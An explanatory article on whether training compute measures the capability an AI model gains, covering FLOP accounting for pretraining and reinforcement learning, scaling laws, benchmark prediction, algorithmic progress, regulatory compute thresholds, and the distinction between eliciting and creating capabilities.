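# Training compute as a measure of the capability an AI model gains

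## What training compute counts, and what it is taken to show

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. Researchers, forecasters and regulators use training compute because outsiders can often estimate it, and because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable.

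Some people treat training compute as a measure of how much a model learned, or of how much it learned in one stage of training. On that view, a stage that used very little compute can only have added very little capability. Whether this is right depends on what the compute count includes and on an assumption about the rate at which models learn.

### Parameters, tokens and the stages of training

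A language model is a large mathematical function. Its parameters are adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, and what the model has learned is stored in their values. The model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and calculates what small change to each parameter would have improved the prediction. It then adjusts all the parameters accordingly, which is called a gradient update. A training run consists of a great many of these updates.

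Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Many developers then continue training on a smaller, selected body of text, such as mathematics, code and worked solutions, in a stage called midtraining. Post-training follows, which Luv Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, divides into three types. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, it adapts to a learned model of people's preferences. In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers, for example by running a unit test or comparing the answer with a known one.

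In RL the model writes its own training text. It gets a problem and produces a complete attempt, called a rollout, which is then scored. Cameron Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, describes the most common public method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each score is adjusted by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight pass a test and earn 1, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. Each pass then gets an adjusted score of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and the update makes the tokens of the passing attempts more likely and those of the failures less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the group contributes nothing to the update, although producing it took the same amount of computation.

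### Counting the operations

Most of a language model's arithmetic happens in layers that multiply a list of input numbers by a grid of parameters. For each token in the forward pass, such a layer multiplies each parameter by one input number and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, so a layer with n parameters uses 2n FLOP per token.

Learning needs a backward pass as well, and *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, has a clean derivation of why it costs twice as much. The computer must find how the error would change with each of the layer's inputs, so that it can carry the correction back to the layer before. That takes another 2n. It must also find how the error would change with each parameter, which is what the update itself uses, and that takes 2n more. The total is 6n per token. For a whole model with N parameters and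 D training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6ND rule is an approximation. Attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to others in the text, requires some computation that grows with the length of the text, and 6ND omits it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, ignored this computation because it was typically less than 10% of the total for the models in question. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these N must count only the active parameters. The total also depends on counting conventions. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP and does not adjust for precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers.

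When a developer has not published N and D, Epoch estimates compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the hours they ran, the chip's peak speed, and the fraction of that speed the run achieved, typically 30 to 50% in large runs. OpenAI's image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of chip time on V100 processors. At 125 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed 30% utilization, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Such estimates can be imprecise. Epoch's best confidence grade allows an error of a factor of 3 in either direction, and its lowest, which covers its figure for GPT-4, allows a factor of 31.

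### Counting reinforcement learning

In RL the model has to generate text before it can train on it. Generating a token takes a forward pass, 2N. Training on that token afterwards takes the usual 6N. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) accordingly puts the cost of one RL step at

2N × (tokens sampled) + 6N × (tokens trained on)

The two token counts can differ because a trainer may discard some rollouts. When the trainer keeps them all, the compute is 8N per token, the figure in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026).

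Other papers count more or fewer passes. Many RL set-ups also run a reference model, a fixed copy used to keep the trained model from drifting too far, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds 2N for it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) includes this and one more forward pass, which recomputes the probabilities the model gave its tokens when it wrote them, for a total of 12N. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) counts each step at 6N and leaves out generation. Two papers could therefore report RL compute figures that differ by a factor of two for identical runs.

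An invented example gives a sense of proportion. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and its developer pretrains it on 10 trillion tokens. That costs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer then runs RL on a million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each and trains on all of them. This makes 10¹⁰ tokens, and at 8N per token the stage costs 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 0.13% of the pretraining figure. The choice of convention moves that share a little:

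| Passes in the count | FLOP per rollout token | Invented RL stage | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 6N | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.10% |
| Generation and training | 8N | 8 × 10²¹ | 0.13% |
| The same, plus a reference model | 10N | 1.0 × 10²² | 0.17% |
| The same, plus recomputed probabilities | 12N | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.20% |

The ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute varies far more among real models. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* collects estimates for several models trained to reason at length before answering. RL for DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 20% of its pretraining compute. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, the figure was under 1% of the compute used for its original base model, and for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning it was under 0.01%. Even the DeepSeek estimate is uncertain. Wolfe quotes 3.75%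 for R1-Zero, a sibling of R1, based on 100,000 GPU hours.

Before the RL stage, Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on worked reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia likewise used the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 for its model. Part of what these models can do came from compute that other companies used, and neither model's RL share includes it. So Phi-4-reasoning's strong benchmark scores don't prove that a minute amount of RL can teach a great deal.

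### From a share of compute to a share of capability

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) states the argument plainly. The company had tuned GPT-3 with RL from human feedback, a form of preference tuning, to produce the InstructGPT models. It suggested that the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that a procedure using less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining had limited ability to teach the model anything new. This account was plausible for InstructGPT, and OpenAI also reported that performance on academic language tests had stayed roughly the same. But the same reasoning, if it holds, applies to any training stage that is small relative to pretraining.

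Written out, the inference has three steps:

1. Learning costs compute. A model changes only through updates to its parameters, and every update takes arithmetic.
2. A stage of training that spent little compute can have taught the model little.
3. So a stage's share of the training compute shows its share of the model's capability.

Capability here means the set of tasks a model can do at a stated success rate, within stated limits on attempts, tokens and tools.

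Step 1 is safe for training of this kind. Step 2 does not follow from it without a ceiling on the rate of learning. Write K for what a stage teaches and C for its compute. Step 1 gives only that K is zero when C is zero. Step 2 needs K ≤ r × C, with a maximum rate r low enough that a small C keeps K small. Step 3 needs more still, namely K = r × C with the same r in every stage. In the invented example pretraining used 750 times the compute of RL. If RL happened to add capability at 750 times the rate per FLOP, the two stages would have contributed equally, and the FLOP counts would look exactly as they do now. Whether rates differ that much in practice is a matter for experiment. (It is also doubtful that capability is the sort of thing one can express as a single number K and divide among stages, but the inference needs it to be.)

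A share of compute can also overstate what a stage of training contributes. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), Steven Byrnes repeats a guess that RL takes 20% of training compute at leading companies, allows that it could be over half, and argues that RL's share of the credit should be much smaller than either figure. He estimates that even at half the compute, RL might supply only 0.01% of the information that training puts into the model. One commenter objected that some bits of information matter far more than others, and that a general habit of reasoning is worth much more than a fact about a local bakery.

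Another commenter asked why companies would use a fifth of their compute on such an inefficient stage of training. The best reply in the thread was that a sensible company shifts compute between stages until the next unit would help about as much in either. If so, an 80/20 split is evidence about the value of the next unit of compute in each stage, but it doesn't show how much each stage contributes in total.

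### Ranking, amount and upper limit

People who use compute as a stand-in for capability make claims of different strengths. The weakest is that, of two models, the one with more training compute is probably more capable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rely on something close to this. They treat training compute of more than 10²³ FLOP, together with the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and gives the counterexample of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to play chess. The ranking claim can hold even if models learn at very different rates, provided the differences seldom reverse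 the order.

Treating compute as an amount is more demanding, because a given multiple of compute must then correspond to a given gain in capability. The title of the LessWrong forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* is one such claim, with task length as the measure of capability. RL complicates these estimates. One commenter there found no published compute figures for OpenAI's reasoning models and had the company's o3 model guess an "effective" figure for each. The commenter extrapolated that month-long tasks would take about 3.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than o3, but conceded that the method "doesn't really make sense".

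OpenAI's remark about InstructGPT treats compute as an upper limit on what a training stage can add. European regulation uses a version of this idea. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only when the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the threshold as a presumption about when a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. For the invented model, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a company could repeat the whole RL stage 249 times without reaching it. The threshold may be reasonable as an administrative rule, but as a claim about learning it depends on the ceiling in step 2, and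 compute could rank models very well even if no such ceiling existed.

### Why forecasters care

The upper-limit reading affects what to expect from more RL. While RL is a small part of total training compute, a developer can multiply it without raising the total much. In the invented example, a tenfold increase adds 1.2%. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had used ten times the compute of its predecessor, o1, and had followed it by only four months. The tenfold figure almost certainly refers to RL compute. At that pace, RL compute in the invented example would catch up with pretraining in about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which Epoch estimated was growing roughly fourfold a year, so the next tenfold increase would take about 20 months instead of four.

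It is harder to tell how much capability those increases bring. If the small early RL stages taught little and mainly made the base model's existing abilities more reliable, the gains might run out once there is little left to make reliable. Ryan Greenblatt lists this as an open question in *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025), though he guessed that performance on software tasks would keep rising smoothly through at least another 100- to 1,000-fold increase in RL compute. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord gives a separate reason for caution, arguing that RL yields far less information per FLOP than pretraining does.

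Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, drew an optimistic conclusion from the same small budgets in January 2025. In the essay that Epoch quotes, he wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for "huge gains", and that companies were working to raise the sum to hundreds of millions and billions. He took the low share of compute as a sign that RL had hardly begun, while others took it as a sign that RL had taught little. Pretraining has scaling laws, fitted curves that predict a model's error from its compute, which help answer such questions. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reported that October that the field had nothing comparable for RL.

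## How well compute predicts capability within one recipe and across recipes

Pretraining scaling laws are the best evidence that compute measures something about what a model has learned. They hold within a recipe, meaning one combination of architecture, data, objective and training algorithm run at different scales. Compute predicts capability much less reliably across recipes.

### The loss curve

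Scaling laws predict a model's loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss at that position is −ln p. A probability of 50% means a loss of 0.69, and 90% means 0.11. Researchers average this over text that the model did not train on. Part of the loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest falls as a power of training compute C:

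L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the irreducible part, while A and α are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs.

Researchers found power laws relating error to the amount of data as early as 1993. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI named scaling laws in 2020 and popularised them for language models (*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, 2026). They advised developers to increase model size faster than the amount of training text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow in equal proportion, and developers still use fitted laws of this kind to plan pretraining. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that at the scale of 2023 models the corrected proportions were equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase in compute. A curve relating compute to error therefore only describes compute divided well between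 parameters and data.

In Hoffmann's fit, α is about 0.154, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or about 0.70. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP has a reducible loss of 0.100. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.030 and takes 9 × 10²¹ more FLOP. The fourth lowers it by 0.010 and takes 9 × 10²⁴ more, a thousand times the compute for a third of the improvement. If the drop in loss measures what pretraining teaches, the amount taught per FLOP falls about 3,000-fold between the first increase and the fourth, even though both belong to the same stage of training and only scale has changed.

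*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calculates from the same exponent that halving the error takes about 90 times the compute. But the exponent varies between setups. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 with a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and different data, and at that value halving the error takes about 1,700 times the compute.

### From loss to benchmarks, and from benchmarks to useful work

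Users want useful abilities from a model, not low loss. Predicting those abilities from compute means predicting loss from compute, benchmark scores from loss, and performance on real tasks from benchmark scores.

Training compute predicts loss closely as long as the recipe and the test text stay fixed. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so developers who test on different text cannot rank their models by loss.

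Fogelson and colleagues derive an idealised curve for the second link. If all T tokens of an answer must be right and each is drawn independently, the chance of a correct answer is exp(−L × T), where L is the reducible loss per token. This chance follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. A score can stay near zero through several tenfold increases in compute, then climb steeply, and then flatten as it nears 100%.

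Scores on actual benchmarks are often harder to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too noisily to extrapolate or showed no trend. The results also depended on which text they used to measure loss. When they used web text, models pretrained on one web collection seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a question-answering benchmark, than models pretrained on another. When they used program code, the order reversed.

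Some of this irregularity probably comes from the range of models in the data. Lourie and colleagues note that one benchmark appeared to show no trend in a second set of models, none above a billion parameters, only because the models' losses were too close together. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a more encouraging recent result, a two-parameter law that fits accuracy directly to training compute, but only within a single recipe and on tasks where the models already beat chance. The paper also cites work in which models with identical pretraining loss differed substantially on benchmarks.

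The third link is the hardest to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. They compared these scores with time horizons measured by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The combined score accounted for 85% of the variation in log time horizon (R² = 0.85), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. Time horizons are also measured on test tasks, so they don't directly measure performance at actual work. Ho and colleagues warn that benchmarks often lack realism, that their own collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that scores depend on the prompt, the software around the model and the compute it may use to answer.

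### What equal preparation changes

Benchmark scores also depend on how well a model's training prepared it for the kind of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examined this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, using 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They estimated pretraining compute with the 6ND rule and tested the models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has mathematical word problems.

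The regression assumes that accuracy stays at chance up to some amount of compute and then rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. It adds a fixed amount to the predicted accuracy of models trained after November 2023. Around that time, developers began reporting practices such as including instruction data in pretraining. On MMLU, the fit had an R² of 0.943, and newer models scored 7.3 percentage points higher than older ones at equal compute. On GSM8K, the difference was 19.1 points.

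Every model was then given the same fine-tuning and tested again. The fine-tuning data for MMLU was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead shrank to 0.5 points on both tests and was no longer statistically significant, while the R² for MMLU rose to 0.989. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning than newer ones, and some that had scored at chance gained ten points or more.

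Two further experiments suggest that the newer models had mostly become better at the test format. In the first, fine-tuning only older models recreated the gap: they beat untouched copies of themselves by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. The second scored MMLU by which answer text a model gave the highest probability, without asking it to pick from a list of options, and the newer models led by less than a point.

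Once all the models had the same preparation, pretraining compute predicted MMLU scores closely, even across recipes. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which had similar pretraining compute and almost nine times as many parameters. But the sample spans about four orders of magnitude in compute, and a high R² is easier to get over that range than among models of similar scale. The sample also contains only base models, so we can't tell from it how well compute ranks models after heavy RL.

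The experiment is evidence against treating a training stage's compute as an upper limit on what that stage can change. The MMLU fine-tuning made three passes over 30 million tokens. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters and about 10²² FLOP of pretraining, that is roughly 0.04% of the pretraining compute, yet it erased the differences between model families. Whether the fine-tuning taught the models anything or only let them use what they already knew is a separate question.

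### The same models in three units

Even with one recipe and equal preparation, the size of a gain depends on the unit used to measure it. Continuing the invented example, the table applies the idealised formula to answers of 20 tokens, then shows the answer length at which the model gets only half of its answers right.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss per token | Accuracy on 20-token answers | Answer length at 50% accuracy |
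|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.100 | 14% | 6.9 tokens |
| 10²² | 0.070 | 25% | 9.9 tokens |
| 10²³ | 0.049 | 37% | 14.1 tokens |
| 10²⁴ | 0.035 | 50% | 20.1 tokens |
| 10²⁵ | 0.024 | 62% | 28.6 tokens |

Each tenfold increase in compute improves loss by less than the one before and answer length by more. Accuracy rises by about the same amount each time over this range, though the gains must shrink as it approaches 100%. The final tenfold increase accounts for 90% of the compute added between the first model and the last, but for 14% of the improvement in loss, 24% in accuracy and 39% in answer length. The share of the capability gain that comes from this increase therefore depends on the measure used.

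Fogelson and colleagues (2026) use this kind of contrast to ask whether a developer with a fixed budget can catch up with one whose spending grows exponentially, if both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) had argued from next-token loss that the gap would close. The 2026 paper, which Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also co-wrote, narrows that claim. It finds that the gap eventually closes on any metric with a ceiling, but closes on a metric without one only if the metric grows more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow.

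Their example is two software engineers. One checks a coding agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right more often. The other cares about how long a task the agent can finish at a tolerable error rate. As models improve, the first engineer will notice less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one, while the second will still notice it. Both measures are valid, so whether ten times the compute is worth it depends on which one matters to the person asking.

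### Better recipes and effective compute

Researchers call improvements in recipes algorithmic progress, and usually measure it by the compute a newer recipe saves. Suppose an old recipe needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain performance and a new one needs 2 × 10²³. The new recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of 5, meaning the old recipe needs 5 times as much compute to match it. Effective compute is a model's actual compute multiplied by this gain. If the gain is the same at every scale, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP on the new recipe has 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute. Definitions vary, and Fogelson and colleagues also count gains in hardware efficiency.

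Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it at about 2.8-fold, which compounds to 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold, compared with growth of about 5-fold a year in the actual compute of the most compute-intensive models. Ho and colleagues' central estimate, based on their combined capability scores, is 6-fold, with a range of 1- to 50-fold.

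That last range is so wide because the method depends on how much capability rises with compute alone, and estimates of that slope differ. Ho and colleagues measure the slope within families of Llama models, where Meta kept the recipe fixed, and attribute any remaining gain in capability to better recipes. They had only three usable families. The Llama 2 slope implies a 4-fold gain per year, and the Llama 3.1 slope implies a 20-fold gain.

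Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They compared modern Transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, with LSTMs, an older type of network, and switched individual improvements on and off. At a modest target loss, all the changes together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate gains. At a lower target loss, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 29-fold. Their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate a long way to reach the compute of 2023. After adding a published estimate for one technique they didn't test, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. Two changes whose value grows with scale, the move to Transformers and Hoffmann's corrected proportions, made up 88% of this on a logarithmic scale.

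If the gain grows with scale, effective compute depends on the reference recipe. In an example from the same paper, a series of increasingly large modern models improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but relative to an ordinary Transformer it shows a twofold gain that does not grow from year to year.

The effect of data quality is harder to estimate. The paper cites a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, while the creators of a newer, curated dataset claimed a factor of 10. Data can also raise a score by resembling the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that when models were given the same fine-tuning, the apparent progress in accuracy per unit of compute since November 2023 fell to about a sixth. Benchmark-based estimates of algorithmic progress, including the 6-fold figure from Ho and colleagues, therefore probably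 include some gains that came from test-like data. Such data may also explain part of a result in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), where newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outperform older ones trained with equal compute. Denain's comparison also leaves out many of the best models, because Epoch has no compute estimates for them.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

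Within one recipe, compute predicted the capability of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reasonably well. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and used it to estimate how much GPT-4.5 should have gained over GPT-4 from ten times the pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 was on the trend or slightly above it, but it was still not competitive. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

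According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, though the exact numbers are uncertain. GPT-5 still did better on most measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, using the method of Ho and colleagues with rescaled numbers. On their original scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 in its "high" setting scores 2.65. The difference is about as much as the best models gained in a year.

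Epoch AI attributes this to a change in post-training. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. From around September 2024, new techniques for training models to reason made scaling up post-training much more effective. By Epoch's rough estimate, developers using these techniques could reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training performs no better than one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training.

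OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks that OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data to do so. The lower figure covers only the final training run, and OpenAI's total research compute probably rose.

If GPT-4.5's recipe improved with compute at the average slope of the Llama families, it would have needed about 28 times as much training compute to reach GPT-5's score. The slopes of the individual families give estimates from 16 to 106 times. Training doesn't account for all of the gain, because GPT-5 in the "high" setting also uses more compute on each question by writing out long reasoning before it answers.

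GPT-5 was not the only exception. Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but did not clearly beat the best models from rival companies.

### A gain expressed in compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used compute-equivalent gains to compare techniques that developers apply after pretraining. Their method has four steps:

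1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure its performance with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the improved performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The authors ran no experiments of their own and worked from published results, which often gave only a lower bound. Toolformer, for example, is a model of about 6 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times the training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. These are some of their estimates:

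| Technique | Gain where it helped most | Gain elsewhere | One-time compute, relative to pretraining | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 | None in translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | Smaller on others | None | 10 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | Not estimated | 0.05% | 200 times |
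| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | More than 67 in mathematics | About 5 on STEM tests | 10% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT | More than 3,900 at following instructions | None on many language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary of the study, reports a typical gain of 5 to 30 on relevant benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure and cautioned that such gains are often confined to one domain, whereas more pretraining tends to help with a wide range of tasks. Toolformer, for example, did not translate noticeably better even with a translation tool. A gain of 5 on one benchmark therefore doesn't make a technique as useful overall as five times the training compute.

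The calculation starts from a measured improvement and converts it into compute. OpenAI argued in the opposite direction, concluding from the small amount of compute used to train InstructGPT further that the model could not have learned much. By the table's estimates, this extra training used 0.31% as much compute as pretraining and improved instruction-following as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 3,900. Although both figures are expressed in terms of compute, the compute used and the improvement gained can't be calculated from each other.

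A huge compute-equivalent gain doesn't prove that a model learned a great deal, because the gain also depends on how steeply performance rises with compute under the old recipe. Where more pretraining barely helps, as is presumably the case for following instructions, even a small improvement converts into an enormous factor. Davidson and colleagues give no figure for tasks that a bare language model cannot do at all, such as operating laboratory equipment, because no amount of extra pretraining would provide a meaningful comparison.

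Researchers choose the conversion factor for effective compute so that models with equal performance have equal effective compute. A close fit between effective compute and capability is therefore partly a result of that choice, and is not evidence that a count of the FLOP actually spent would have predicted capability.

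## Eliciting a capability and creating one

OpenAI's suggestion that RL had unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had relies on the distinction between what later papers call elicitation and creation. Elicitation makes a model reliable at something it could already do, while creation gives it an ability it did not have before. It is hard to tell what a model could already do, because it draws its tokens at random from the probabilities it computes and so may fail a problem nine times and solve it on the tenth.

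### Counting attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

Nobody knows s exactly. Researchers therefore make n attempts, count the c successes, and work out how often a random selection of k attempts would include at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − ways(n − c, k) / ways(n, k)

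Here ways(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Two successes in 64 attempts give a pass@1 of 3.1% and a pass@8 of 23.6%.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose ordinary accuracy, or pass@1, rises from 30% to 60%. The model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more consistent on problems it sometimes solved before. To separate the two, the paper defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it solves at least once under unlimited sampling. Training expands capability if the trained model's set contains a problem that the base model's set lacks.

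For models that use tools, they also fix the number of rounds of tool use in each attempt. To find the nationality of a film's director, a model may need to search for the director and then for the director's nationality, because it can't write the second query until it has read the first result.

### The trouble with unlimited attempts

Taken literally, this definition makes expansion impossible. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The result is never exactly zero, so every token has some chance at every position, and so does every finite string. With no limit on attempts, any model will eventually produce any answer that fits within its maximum length.

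If a randomly initialized network gives roughly the same probability to each of the 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, it will generate a particular 500-token proof with a probability of about (10⁻⁵)⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰. Because this is greater than zero, the theorem lies inside the untrained network's capability boundary, along with every other theorem that has a short enough proof. Pretraining the network on ten trillion tokens would not add any problems to that set. The argument that RL creates no capability because the base model could already have produced the answer therefore applies equally to pretraining.

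The random network is just as likely to output any other string of that length, so it contains no useful information about the proof. Whoever checks the output does all the work of finding the proof.

Developers can restrict sampling to the most likely tokens, which sets some probabilities to zero, but the boundary then depends on a setting in the sampling software. In practice, Zhai and colleagues measure the boundary by whether a model solves a problem within 64 attempts. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts would have a 53% chance of failing all 64, which would put the problem outside its measured boundary.

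### A definition with a budget

Limiting the number of attempts solves this problem. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls a question accessible to a model if the model's chance of success per attempt exceeds a small positive threshold. The paper notes that n attempts will rarely produce a success if the chance per attempt is far below 1/n. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) uses the term "accessible support" for the behaviours a model can produce in practice within finite budgets.

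The two notions can then be stated for a given budget of attempts, tokens and tools:

- Training elicits a capability if the base model already had a good chance of success within a realistic budget, and the trained model succeeds reliably.
- Training creates a capability if the base model had almost no chance of success within any realistic budget, and the trained model succeeds reliably.

Suppose a base model solves one problem on 1% of attempts and another on one attempt in a billion. In 256 attempts at the first problem, it has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of succeeding at least once. In a million attempts at the second, it has only about a 0.1% chance. If training makes the model reliable on both, the training has elicited the solution to the first problem and created the solution to the second.

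The two cases also differ in how much compute they require. For the hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, generating a 10,000-token attempt takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. An even chance of solving the problem with a 1% success rate requires 69 attempts. For the problem with a one-in-a-billion success rate, it requires about 693 million attempts, or 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is nearly a quarter of the model's pretraining compute.

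Whether training is said to elicit a capability or create one depends on how many attempts the base model is given. Someone who sampled ten billion attempts would almost certainly see the one-in-a-billion solution, and would call the same training elicitation. There is no natural cut-off, so a claim that RL created a capability, or failed to, means little without the number of attempts. This applies to all experiments that compare base models with RL-trained ones.

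Short answers are also a problem because a model can guess them. If the answers to a test are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a program that guesses uniformly has a 64% chance of answering a given question correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. A success at large k is therefore better evidence of capability when someone has also checked the reasoning, or when the answer is too long to guess. Pass@k also assumes there is a way to identify the successful attempt. A user with 256 answers and no way to check them gains little from the two or three that are right, so elicitation can be very useful even though it adds no new capability in this sense.

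### Four regimes

Li and Liu start from a common form of RL in which the model earns a reward for good answers and pays a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For this objective, the ideal trained model has a simple formula:

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

The base model gives answer y probability p₀(y), and the answer earns reward R(y). Training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, which gives the trained model's probability q(y). The name "free-energy view" comes from the objective, which has the same form as free energy in physics.

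If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and β = 0.1, the factor for correct answers is e¹⁰, about 22,000. This raises a success rate of 1% to 99.6%, but a success rate of one in a billion to only 0.002%. A weaker penalty, β = 0.04, gives a factor of 72 billion, which raises the one-in-a-billion rate to 98.6%.

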